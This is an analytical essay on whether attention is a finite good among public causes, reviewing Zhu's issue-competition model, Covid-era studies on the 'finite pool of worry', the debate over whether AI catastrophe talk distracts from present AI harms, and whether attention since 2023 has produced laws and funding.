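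When Zhu wrote, an evening newscast on an American network had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Cable channels and specialist magazines were adding to the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered. He was more confident that they had not increased the number people could follow, since the day still had 24 hours and a person can concentrate on only a few things. In studies he cited, people could name as many important issues as they liked, and on average they named no more than four or five.

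People also attend first to problems that affect them directly. Hilgartner and Bosk called the concern left over for other people's problems "surplus compassion", and thought there might be very little of it. Zhu gives the example of Americans worrying less about international problems when their own economy is doing badly. If this is right, fear of losing a job to AI competes with worry about the cost of living, while fear of an AI catastrophe probably competes with fear of other distant dangers for a much smaller amount of concern.

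The weakest part of Zhu's argument is the step from a limit on the public's attention to a limit on the whole political system's. He conceded that ordinary citizens may have little direct influence on policy. The takeover rules that Culpepper studied took shape while the public paid almost no attention, so the public's capacity is very unlikely to have limited them. With technical AI rules, aides and committee chairs may run out of time long before the public runs out of attention.

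### Zhu's equation

Researchers before Zhu often studied one issue at a time, checking whether more news about it led to more concern about it. Zhu added the other issues. In words, his model is:

change in concern about an issue = people its coverage draws from other issues − people whom other issues' coverage draws away

He called these two flows recruitment and defection. Xu, Wu and colleagues, in *Visual Analysis of Topic Competition on Social Media*, with Zhu among the co-authors, later restated the model with a separate equation for each issue. In slightly simplified notation, the equation for issue i is:

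Δpᵢ = mᵢ × Σ(bᵢⱼ × pⱼ) − pᵢ × Σ(bⱼᵢ × mⱼ)

Here p is the share of the public that considers an issue important, and m is the amount of news about it, both in the previous period. The sums run over every other issue, j. The coefficient bᵢⱼ measures how strongly news about issue i attracts people who were concerned about issue j.

Suppose 20% of people name a war as the country's most important problem and 10% name the budget deficit. Last week there were 100 stories on the war and 20 on the deficit, and both coefficients are 0.001. News about the war draws 0.001 × 100 × 10, or 1 percentage point, from the deficit. News about the deficit draws 0.001 × 20 × 20, or 0.4 points, from the war. The net effect is a shift of 0.6 points from the deficit to the war.

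The changes always add up to zero, whatever numbers go in, so the equation assumes that total concern is fixed. Fitting it to data can show which issues draw people away from which others, but not whether the total could have grown.

### Deficit, war and recession, 1990–91

Zhu tested the model on the three issues that Americans most often named as the country's most important problem between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared the counts with opinion polls over 48 weeks.

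His theory predicted that news about each issue would draw people from both of the others, so all six coefficients should be positive and statistically significant.

| News about | Attracted people concerned about | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | War | 0.53 | Yes |
| War | Deficit | 0.47 | Yes |
| Recession | War | About 0.2 | No |
| Recession | Deficit | 0.05 | No |
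| Deficit | Recession | −0.10 | Yes |
| War | Recession | −0.11 | Yes |

The deficit and the war clearly drew public attention away from each other. The war gained attention after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and again as American-led forces gathered in the Gulf. The deficit gained attention in October, around a shutdown of the federal government.

The recession gained public attention from news about the war and the deficit, which is the opposite of what the theory predicted. Zhu attributes this to reporters who, when covering either issue, often speculated about damage to the economy. News about one problem can therefore draw attention to another.

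Zhu concluded that competition was the main pattern because four of the six relationships fitted his prediction. But two of those four were the coefficients for news about the recession, which were positive but not significant. A stricter count would treat them as unclear, leaving two relationships that fit the theory and two that contradict it.

Zhu listed several other reasons for caution. The three issues made up only about 40% of poll answers, and he called it unrealistic to assume that they competed only with one another. His data described the public as a whole, so a rise in concern about the war and a fall in concern about the deficit wouldn't show that the same people had switched. He also cited a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either unrelated or mutually reinforcing.

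Zhu had only 16 polls to cover 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls, so most of the weekly figures are estimates. That probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

In a preliminary test, Zhu found that the usual method of studying one issue at a time overestimated by 30% to 78% how much news about an issue raised concern about it. An AI safety group could make the same mistake if it credits its press coverage with every rise in concern, since some of the rise may have come from a competing issue losing attention.

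### Longer and newer evidence

A study of three issues over ten months can't establish a general rule. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) examined Gallup's most-important-problem polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mainly competed for Americans' concern. The balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that period. This is somewhat surprising, since Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhu and Maxwell McCombs which found that competition had grown tougher and issues were replacing one another faster.

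Peng and Zhu found that issues involving materialist values, such as economic and physical security, were more likely to compete for attention, while those involving postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to gain attention together. Worries about AI could belong to either group, since unemployment and physical danger are materialist concerns, while privacy and the meaning of work are closer to postmaterialist ones.

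Gallup's question makes a finding of competition more likely, because most people name only one problem even though they are allowed to name more. Peng and Zhu's result is therefore strong evidence that issues compete for salience, but much weaker evidence that they compete for concern.

Counts of news stories and posts don't have this problem. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park, 2017) used them to study the aftermath of the Sewol ferry disaster, which killed more than 300 people in South Korea in April 2014. Many Koreans blamed the government for a botched rescue. Attention then turned to the ferry's owner, Yu Byung-eun, and critics suspected the government of using him as a scapegoat.

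Jang and Park measured daily attention to the government and to Yu for 122 days, allowing for long-term trends and the day of the week. When online news about Yu was one standard deviation (a typical day-to-day variation) above normal, news about the government was on average 0.29 standard deviations below its own normal level. The figure was 0.36 on Twitter and 0.25 on blogs. Two conservative newspapers and two liberal ones showed the same pattern, although the liberal papers had good reason to keep the government in the news.

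The results for Twitter and blogs are the most interesting, because those sites have almost unlimited space. The limit there is presumably people's time and interest, as Zhu thought. But Jang and Park also found that tweets about Yu tended to follow news about him, so the pattern on Twitter may partly reflect limited space in the news. The government and Yu were also two targets of blame in a single story, so their competition for attention is weak evidence about whether a story on AI displaces one on pandemics.

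Two other studies differ somewhat on whether total attention online is fixed. According to *Measurements of the competitive characteristics of multi-topic propagation in online social networks* (2015), total attention on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, was almost stable. Users mostly moved from existing topics to new ones, or between similar ones. *Assessing the Carrying Capacity of Twitter and Online News*, which covers two years, reports that daily volume varied more on Twitter than in online news, though it did not always rise when something important happened. Total attention can apparently grow on some days, but advocates can't count on it.

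### Moving attention between the two problems

On the finite-good view, attention gained by one cause is lost to another. A grant that pays for research without seeking attention does as much good as it did when only money was counted, so another $1 million still does 0.5 units of good on Problem One and 0.25 on Problem Two. The estimate for a grant that pays for publicity must also include the loss to the causes that lose attention.

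Suppose the value of attention is logarithmic, like that of money. If a problem receives attention A, the value of that attention is k × ln(A), and we can again set k at 100 for both problems. The results can be compared between the two problems, but not with the 0.5 and 0.25 units above, because this k describes attention rather than money.

Problem One has attention priced at $800 million and Problem Two has $100 million. If a campaign moves $10 million of attention from Problem Two to Problem One, then:

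gain to Problem One = 100 × ln(810/800) = 1.24 units

loss to Problem Two = 100 × ln(100/90) = 10.54 units

The campaign succeeds in raising attention to Problem One by 1.24 units, or about 1%, but Problem Two loses 10.54 units, a tenth of what it had. Together, the two problems end up with 9.3 fewer units of attention. The campaign would be a net gain only if Problem One were more than about 8.5 times as important as Problem Two (10.54 ÷ 1.24).

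A very small transfer would break even if Problem One were exactly eight times as important as Problem Two, because Problem One has eight times the attention. The present split would then be the best possible one. If the problems are equally important, as the example assumes, each should have $450 million of attention. Moving $10 million from Problem One to Problem Two would do a net 8.3 units of good.

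This ranking doesn't depend on the price of attention, because only proportions matter. It does depend on who is making it. A group devoted to Problem One has no reason to subtract Problem Two's loss, but a foundation that funds both does. The foundation could even pay for two campaigns that take the same attention back from each other. Zhu similarly argued that one interest group's success leads its rivals to organise, and that their efforts can largely cancel out.

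The logarithm is a less reliable assumption for attention than for money. Zhu quotes the observation that politicians often "prefer to deal with one problem at a time". If a legislature acts only on the few problems at the top of its list, attention may achieve almost nothing until a problem gets there. Suppose Congress would take up Problem One at $810 million but not at $800 million, and would ignore Problem Two at either $100 million or $90 million. Moving $10 million from Problem Two to Problem One would then be worth it, even if the problems were equally important. The finite-good view can still be true, but it would favour concentrating attention rather than spreading it.

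### Attention that comes from entertainment

An obvious objection is that AI risk can gain attention without taking it from another serious problem. Someone who reads about AI safety might otherwise have watched a football match or read about a celebrity's divorce, in which case no work on a serious problem suffers.

Zhu's own evidence partly supports this. He notes that television drew people away from radio and newspapers, and that activities outside the home later drew them away from television. People shift time between news and leisure, so the total time they give to public problems can change even though the length of the day is fixed.

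How much this helps depends on what share of the attention comes from causes that matter. The table gives some possibilities for a $10 million gain.

| Who gains $10 million of attention | Where it comes from | Gain | Loss | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem One | All from Problem Two | 1.24 | 10.54 | −9.3 |
| Problem One | Half from Problem Two, half from entertainment | 1.24 | 5.13 | −3.9 |
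| Problem One | All from entertainment | 1.24 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Problem Two | All from entertainment | 9.53 | 0 | 9.5 |

The campaign for Problem One does no net good if about an eighth of the attention it gains comes from Problem Two, so nearly all of that attention would have to come from entertainment for the campaign to be worthwhile. Even if all of it came from entertainment, the same attention would do almost eight times as much good on Problem Two.

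But it may be too pessimistic to assume that the whole loss falls on Problem Two. In Zhu's equation, if every coefficient is the same, news about one issue draws people from the others in proportion to how many are following each. Suppose all public attention is worth $10 billion, and Problem One's extra $10 million is drawn proportionally from everything else. Problem Two then loses only about $0.1 million of attention and 0.11 units of good. Every equally important cause loses the same 0.11 units, whatever its size, because under the logarithmic rule, equal percentage cuts do equal harm. Problem One's gain outweighs the total loss as long as there are no more than eleven such causes. If celebrity news and sport make up most of the rest, publicity for Problem One could easily be worthwhile.

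Many users in the Weibo study moved between similar topics, which is a reason to doubt that the loss spreads so evenly. People who start reading about AI risk may be those who used to read about climate change or pandemics rather than football.

Causes are more likely to compete for attention in legislatures than in newspapers. A newspaper can make room for AI by cutting football coverage, but an extra committee hearing on AI has to displace other public business or a member's time with constituents and donors. Some of that business is trivial, but it also includes bills on highways and farming. However, one hearing can serve two causes, as Amodei's 2023 testimony on biological attacks did for AI risk and pandemics.

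## Does attention to one risk reduce attention to another?

When a new risk takes over the news, people post less about other risks but mostly stay as worried about them as before. The best evidence comes from Covid-19, which arrived so suddenly that researchers could compare people's other worries before and after it. The evidence on AI is thinner, and most of it concerns the narrower question of whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now.

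### Climate change during the pandemic

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Research on the 2008 recession seemed to support this, since some people responded to hard times by doubting that climate change was real or serious.

Covid allowed a stronger test. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China as the pandemic spread. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The team concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but found little evidence that worry is. Weber co-wrote the paper, and the result is more credible because it counts against her own hypothesis.

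*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier conference poster by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, mostly from six cities. When Covid took up more of the news, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment took up more. Covid was putting people out of work, so it was hard to report on Covid and unemployment separately. Zhu found a similar pattern for 1990, when news about the Gulf conflict raised concern about the recession.

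Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a fairly strict lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. 55% chose climate change as the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid.

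Other events could have hidden a fall in concern about climate change. Between the two surveys, Britain had school climate strikes and Extinction Rebellion protests, and Australia had severe wildfires. Evensen and colleagues doubted that these could have offset the effect of Covid, which affected people more directly. They also found that people who had heard about such events were no more likely than others to change their view of how serious climate change was.

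Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, compared Canadians' answers in December 2019 and May 2020. In words, their equation is:

concern = a person's usual level + any change common to everyone + α × local spread of Covid

If Covid crowded out climate change, α should be negative. The estimate was slightly positive, at 0.04 standard deviations, and too close to zero to mean much. However, the middle term absorbs any change that affected all Canadians equally. Covid filled the national news even in places with few cases, so a national fall in concern about climate change would not show up in α. The result is therefore weaker evidence than the British survey, which would have picked up such a fall.

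The same team also found that addressing two crises together can increase public support. In 2021 they asked Americans and Canadians to choose between pairs of Covid relief packages with randomly varied contents. Adding popular climate measures raised support for a package by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada. This fits Kingdon's idea that a crisis can open a window for proposals already prepared, though agreeing to a combined package in a survey is easier than passing one.

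### Why the Twitter evidence seems to conflict

The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, by contrast, interpreted their results as support for the finite pool of worry. According to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022), they analysed nearly 19 million tweets from 2019 to 2021. As Covid cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger.

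*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extends the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets and controls for hurricanes, wildfires, news coverage and the 2020 US election. The same pattern appears, strongest in 2020 and weaker in each of the next two years.

Both sides agree that people posted less about climate change, but they disagree about whether the words in the remaining tweets measure worry. The researchers scored emotions using lexicons, lists of words that tend to express fear, anger and other emotions. The scores reflect only what people write, so the average score can change because different people are posting.

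Suppose people post 1,000 tweets about climate change a day. Frightened members of the public write 600, and scientists and officials write the other 400 in neutral language. When Covid arrives, half of the frightened group switch to tweeting about that instead. This leaves 700 climate tweets a day, and the share that express fear falls from 60% to 43%. An analyst would see less attention and less fear, although everyone who switched might still tell a pollster that climate change terrifies them.

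Surveys have the opposite weakness, because the pollster brings the subject up. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) point out that respondents may claim to be concerned because it sounds good, so they measured what people did on Facebook instead. Before 24 March 2020, a median of 0.25% of the links that Americans shared each day mentioned climate change or global warming. From then until early August, the median was 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop wasn't just the result of people sharing more links on other subjects. Sharing of climate links rose again during the autumn wildfires, most of all in the western states, and then fell back.

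But people who exaggerate their concern in one survey probably do so in the next, so exaggeration can't easily explain why the same British respondents' answers barely changed. A simpler explanation is that the surveys measured concern, while posts and shared links are closer to salience. Evensen and colleagues found both patterns in the UK, where their respondents stayed worried while the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

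Worry about climate change may also be unusually stable. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since the studies of the 2008 recession. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool mixed. Newer worries might be easier to displace. Few people had thought about AI catastrophe before 2023, so the climate results may understate how much another crisis would reduce concern about AI catastrophe.

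### The distraction hypothesis

For AI, the argument has mostly been about two sets of risks from the same technology. The distraction hypothesis is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. It became common in 2023, when AI risk was suddenly in the news.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called talk of AI catastrophe "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" and said it was diverting attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the "sci-fi narrative" distracts from problems people could start working on now. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, worried that such talk "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". In Scientific American,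 the researchers Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using fears of catastrophe to misdirect regulators.

Some of these critics think the distraction is deliberate, while others think it happens regardless of intent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of AI companies, sees talk of an existential threat as a diversion by people who invest heavily in those companies. But a company could try to distract regulators and fail, or distract them without meaning to, so we can't tell from its motives whether attention moves.

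Most of the critics simply asserted that attention would move. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, explained how it might happen:

1. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose among them.
2. People take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention gathers on a few subjects.
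3. Regulators who deal with AI will therefore concentrate on some of its risks and neglect others.
4. If they write rules with superintelligence in mind, those rules may not suit present problems, and they will have less time for rules that do.

Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the public release of AI models, which might help to stop an AI system spreading beyond human control but could make it harder to keep the technology transparent or prevent monopolies. These remedies would conflict even if legislators had unlimited time. The distraction hypothesis depends on the other part of the argument, that capacity is limited.

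They don't want research on existential risk from AI to stop, and they accept that talk of rogue superintelligence can interest policymakers in AI safety. But they object to making this risk a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

The argument is weakest at the third step, which treats the time available for AI as fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, shows why this matters. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his own sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, imagines two neighbouring fields, A and B, that together make up a wider field C. A could be work on catastrophic risks, B work on present harms, and C all work on AI's effects on society. Then:

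change in attention to B = change in attention to C − change in attention to A

Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, with 20 on catastrophic risks and 80 on present harms. After news coverage of catastrophic risks, legislators raise the time they spend on them to 50 hours. If the total stays at 100, the time for present harms falls to 50 hours. If legislators respond to the coverage by spending 150 hours on AI, present harms get 100 hours. The extra 50 hours must come from elsewhere in the legislature's schedule, but they could come from time spent on farming or tax.

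### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in the UK, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

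Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks results that stay statistically significant after correcting for testing many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
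| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. It didn't consistently make them take present harms less seriously, and in the first experiment they also thought AI was more capable of causing those harms. Participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

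The only result that favours the distraction hypothesis is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, where the p-value implies a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. The experiments therefore make a large loss of concern very unlikely, but they don't rule out a slight one.

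The experiments also measured only one kind of attention. Participants could give every problem a high score, so they didn't have to choose between catastrophe and bias as a legislator with limited time would. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

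An earlier experiment had a similar result. Häggström reports that in Friedrich (2023), people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling present harms. He calls this work preliminary.

### What happened to present harms in 2023

Experiments can't show what happened to laws and grants. In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety camp, looked for signs that the burst of attention to AI risk that spring had hurt work on present harms. He considered five kinds of evidence and thought each was weak by itself.

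President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills that year on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

The UK's AI Safety Summit is the clearest evidence that attention to existential risk does crowd out attention to present harms. Of its four roundtables on risks, three covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but gave it less weight than the executive order because the organisers had said that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. That defence is reasonable only if those bodies then gave present harms the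 time that the summit didn't.

His second kind of evidence was Google searches. He estimated how searches for 14 topics, people and organisations changed when searches about existential risk rose, allowing for interest in AI as a whole. For ten of the 14, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. The other four split evenly:

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
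|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, and searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0, so the negative result for copyright doesn't mean that people lost interest in it. The estimates mean only that searches were lower than the model would otherwise predict in weeks when existential risk was a popular search. The model also assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted was false. A lawsuit over training data, for instance, could raise interest in copyright in a week when nobody was writing about extinction.

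Third, prominent critics of AI's present harms gained Twitter followers faster during the burst of attention than before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, all had sudden jumps. Some of those followers probably came because the critics were attacking talk of extinction.

Grants also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these decisions may partly reflect priorities from before the spring.

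Grunewald's last comparison was with environmentalism, where few people complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing or lost habitats. He didn't find this very reassuring. He thought that the complaint was rare mainly because few environmentalists care only about present damage, and that those few do complain about climate change taking all the attention.

All these figures are from a period when ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI. Present harms gained attention in 2023, but they might have gained more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, attention to both subjects grew at once, which is evidence against the fixed total of attention that the distraction hypothesis requires.

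### Opinions, coalitions and reputations

Narayanan had doubted the case for focusing on extinction. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, which he wrote with Lazar and Howard, appeared on 30 May 2023, the same day as the statement on extinction. It argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in April 2025, Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong to think that attention to extinction distracts from other risks, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

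Narayanan separated two versions of the worry. The first, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, is that people who hear about catastrophe care less about present harms. The second is that advocates for AI safety gain influence over policy at the expense of advocates for AI ethics. He thought events had not supported the second version either. He saw the two coalitions as having often benefited from each other's work since Biden's executive order, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

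His example of the executive order is fair, but it comes from an administration that wanted to regulate AI and could include both coalitions' requests in a long document. Under a government that wants few rules, the two coalitions might have to compete for the one bill that could pass.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued the reverse in 2025, saying that campaigns about AI ethics were "poisoning the well" for concerns about existential risk. By his account, the word "safety" had become so unwelcome to the Trump administration and many in Congress that it was hard to get them to listen, though the same people would often engage with existential risk once somebody explained it.

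Mowshowitz offered no data beyond his impressions of Washington. In his account, legislators have time for the subject but refuse it because of its associations, so the mechanism isn't crowding out. It is closer to a negative value of *a* in the multiplier formula, where the wrong kind of attention makes each hour of advocacy less effective.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't test Mowshowitz's claim. They were designed to test whether reading about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms, and a reader of Mowshowitz's argument pointed out that the result need not hold in reverse. Someone who comes to see bias as the real problem with AI might support a fix for bias and think nothing more is needed. Hoes and Gilardi did include a group who read only about present harms, so their design could also test whether such reading reduces concern about catastrophe.

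Häggström found that most of the calls for the other side to be quiet came from people in AI ethics, though he had expected the two camps to accuse each other of distraction equally. This imbalance doesn't show which camp is losing attention, because people who think extinction is a fantasy will regard any time spent on it as wasted, even if their own work loses nothing.

### Climate change, pandemics and other causes

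Richards and colleagues also predicted that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. Donors who choose between causes have more reason to care about this possible distraction than about the dispute within the AI field.

So few Americans name technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls that AI can't have drawn many of them away from other problems. But about as few name the environment, so if most of AI's gain came from people who would otherwise have named it, the environment could have lost a large share of its mentions in a shift too small for Gallup to detect.

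AI also draws some attention to the environment, because many opponents of data centres object to the environmental damage. Coverage of one problem seems to increase attention to another when reporters can't easily discuss them separately, as with Covid and unemployment. AI coverage could also draw attention to pandemics, as with Amodei's testimony on biological attacks. Nuclear war is less connected to most AI news, and migration is hardly connected at all.

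Money for AI risk displaces other causes only if the donor would otherwise have supported them. Anthropic probably would not have spent its donation to Public First Action on malaria instead. Displacement is more likely at a foundation that ranks problems by neglectedness, because its staff compare AI directly with pandemics and its budget for the year may be fixed. To measure displacement, a researcher would need the same funders' total budgets and grants by cause from before and after 2023. A fall in the share going to pandemics would not be enough to show displacement, since the amount could have risen while AI funding grew faster.

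The same caution applies to legislatures. More hearings on AI would show displacement only if hearings on something else fell, and even then another event might have caused the drop. In 2026, for example, Congress was also dealing with a war with Iran.

### Which kinds of attention are rival

Concern about one risk doesn't seem to reduce concern about another, at least over the minutes or months that these researchers studied. Subjects do seem to compete for news space, posts and salience, but mostly with unrelated subjects. AI catastrophe and AI's present harms are closely related, so the distraction hypothesis is less plausible than the broader worry that AI takes attention from other causes. The Weibo study casts some doubt on this, because users there often moved between similar topics.

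An hour that a legislator spends on one issue can't be spent on another, but time for AI catastrophe need not come from time for AI bias. Issues also compete for staff capacity in the short run, but less so over several years, because a legislature can hire and train more aides if it is willing to pay for them.

The share of British tweets about "climate" fell by about 0.08 percentage points, while "covid" tweets made up 1.5% of all tweets. Even if every lost climate tweet had been replaced by one about Covid, these would account for only about 5% of the Covid tweets, so most of the attention to Covid must have come from elsewhere.

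Suppose a campaign gains $10 million of attention for Problem One in the two-problem example, and we value attention as before, with k at 100.

| What the campaign gains | Share taken from Problem Two | Gain | Loss | Net good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | None | 1.24 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Posts, at the rate climate change lost them to Covid | 5% | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Hearings, if Problem Two loses every hour | 100% | 1.24 | 10.54 | −9.3 |

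At 5%, the campaign still does more good than harm. But it could draw attention from several causes at once, as Covid did from climate change and other subjects. If three causes the size of Problem Two each lost attention equal to 5% of the campaign's gain, the combined loss would be 1.5 units and the campaign would do slight harm overall.

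## Has attention turned into laws, budgets and staff?

Since 2023, the European Union and three US states have passed binding rules on the most capable AI models, and Britain has built a well-funded institute to test them. The number of people working on AI safety has probably more than doubled over the same period. But some of this work began before the public had noticed AI risk, and Congress has passed no comparable law. Attention seems to have brought people into the field, but its effect on laws and funding is less clear.

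### What usually follows a burst of attention

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner studied decades of US federal budgets in *The Politics of Attention* (2005). Most programmes' budgets barely change from year to year, but very large changes happen much more often than a bell curve would predict. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to legislators' limited attention, which leads them to ignore signs of a problem for years and then respond all at once. If this explanation is right, three years of attention to AI risk with little effect on budgets would not show that attention never changes them.

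It is hard to show that attention causes the large changes, because policy also attracts attention. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, give the example of crime in the United States in the mid-1980s. Rising crime drew press coverage, which led to more policymaking, which led to more coverage, and the cycle continued after crime had stopped rising. They also describe a study by Wolfe, which found that news coverage affected how quickly a bill passed but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

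In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that people discover a problem with alarm and expect a quick solution, then lose interest as they realise what solving it would require. But the agencies and programmes that governments create during the alarm usually outlast it. By this account, polls taken after interest has faded are a poorer guide to what attention achieved than the institutions that are still working.

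Those institutions also need money. Fernández-i-Marín, Hinterleitner and colleagues, in *Do Governments Put Their Money Where Their Mouth Is?*, studied when new social policies in 15 European countries came with extra resources between 1990 and 2020. They listed 175 possible policies, each combining one of 25 target groups with one of seven instruments, such as a means-tested benefit. Their measure is:

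resources for new policies = % growth in the social budget ÷ e^(rise in the share of the 175 policies in use, in percentage points)

If a country's social budget grows by 4% and the share of policies in use rises by one point, the result is about 1.5. If the share rises by three points, the result is only 0.2, because the same money has to support many more policies. The calculation also adjusts for the cost of the benefits themselves, since a larger pension bill doesn't give officials more time to process claims.

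Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues found that governments provided more resources when parties devoted more of their manifestos to welfare. This result is fairly weak, since it was significant only at the 90% level in the main model, and the effect disappeared when salience was measured by what citizens called the most important issues. Governments likely to lose the next election provided less, perhaps because they expected to be out of office before anyone noticed that a policy wasn't working. The researchers use the term "empty responsiveness" for a policy passed to satisfy the public but left without the means to work.

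The same team repeated the analysis for environmental policy, and salience no longer made a clear difference. Resources instead rose with the number of environmental groups per head. The team argues that citizens notice when a family benefit arrives late but can't easily tell whether a factory meets its emission limits, so specialist groups have to check.

AI safety rules look more like environmental rules than like family benefits, because hardly any voter could judge whether a company had properly tested a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. If the comparison holds, a few organisations that can check companies' work may do more to get inspectors funded than a rise in public concern would. But the evidence is only a correlation, and a country that cares about the environment may have both more campaigners and larger budgets.

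### What Covid-19 left behind

Congress spent trillions of dollars on the Covid-19 emergency but much less on preventing the next pandemic. Covid-19 should have been an easy case for turning attention into prevention, because it dominated the news for two years and killed more than a million Americans.

In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for more than $80 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics. Congress didn't provide the money, but that December it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness.

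The main US preparedness law, which covers programmes such as the national stockpile of medicines, then partly lapsed. Its core authorities expired in 2023, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). On 24 November 2026, more than three years later, Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew those authorities.

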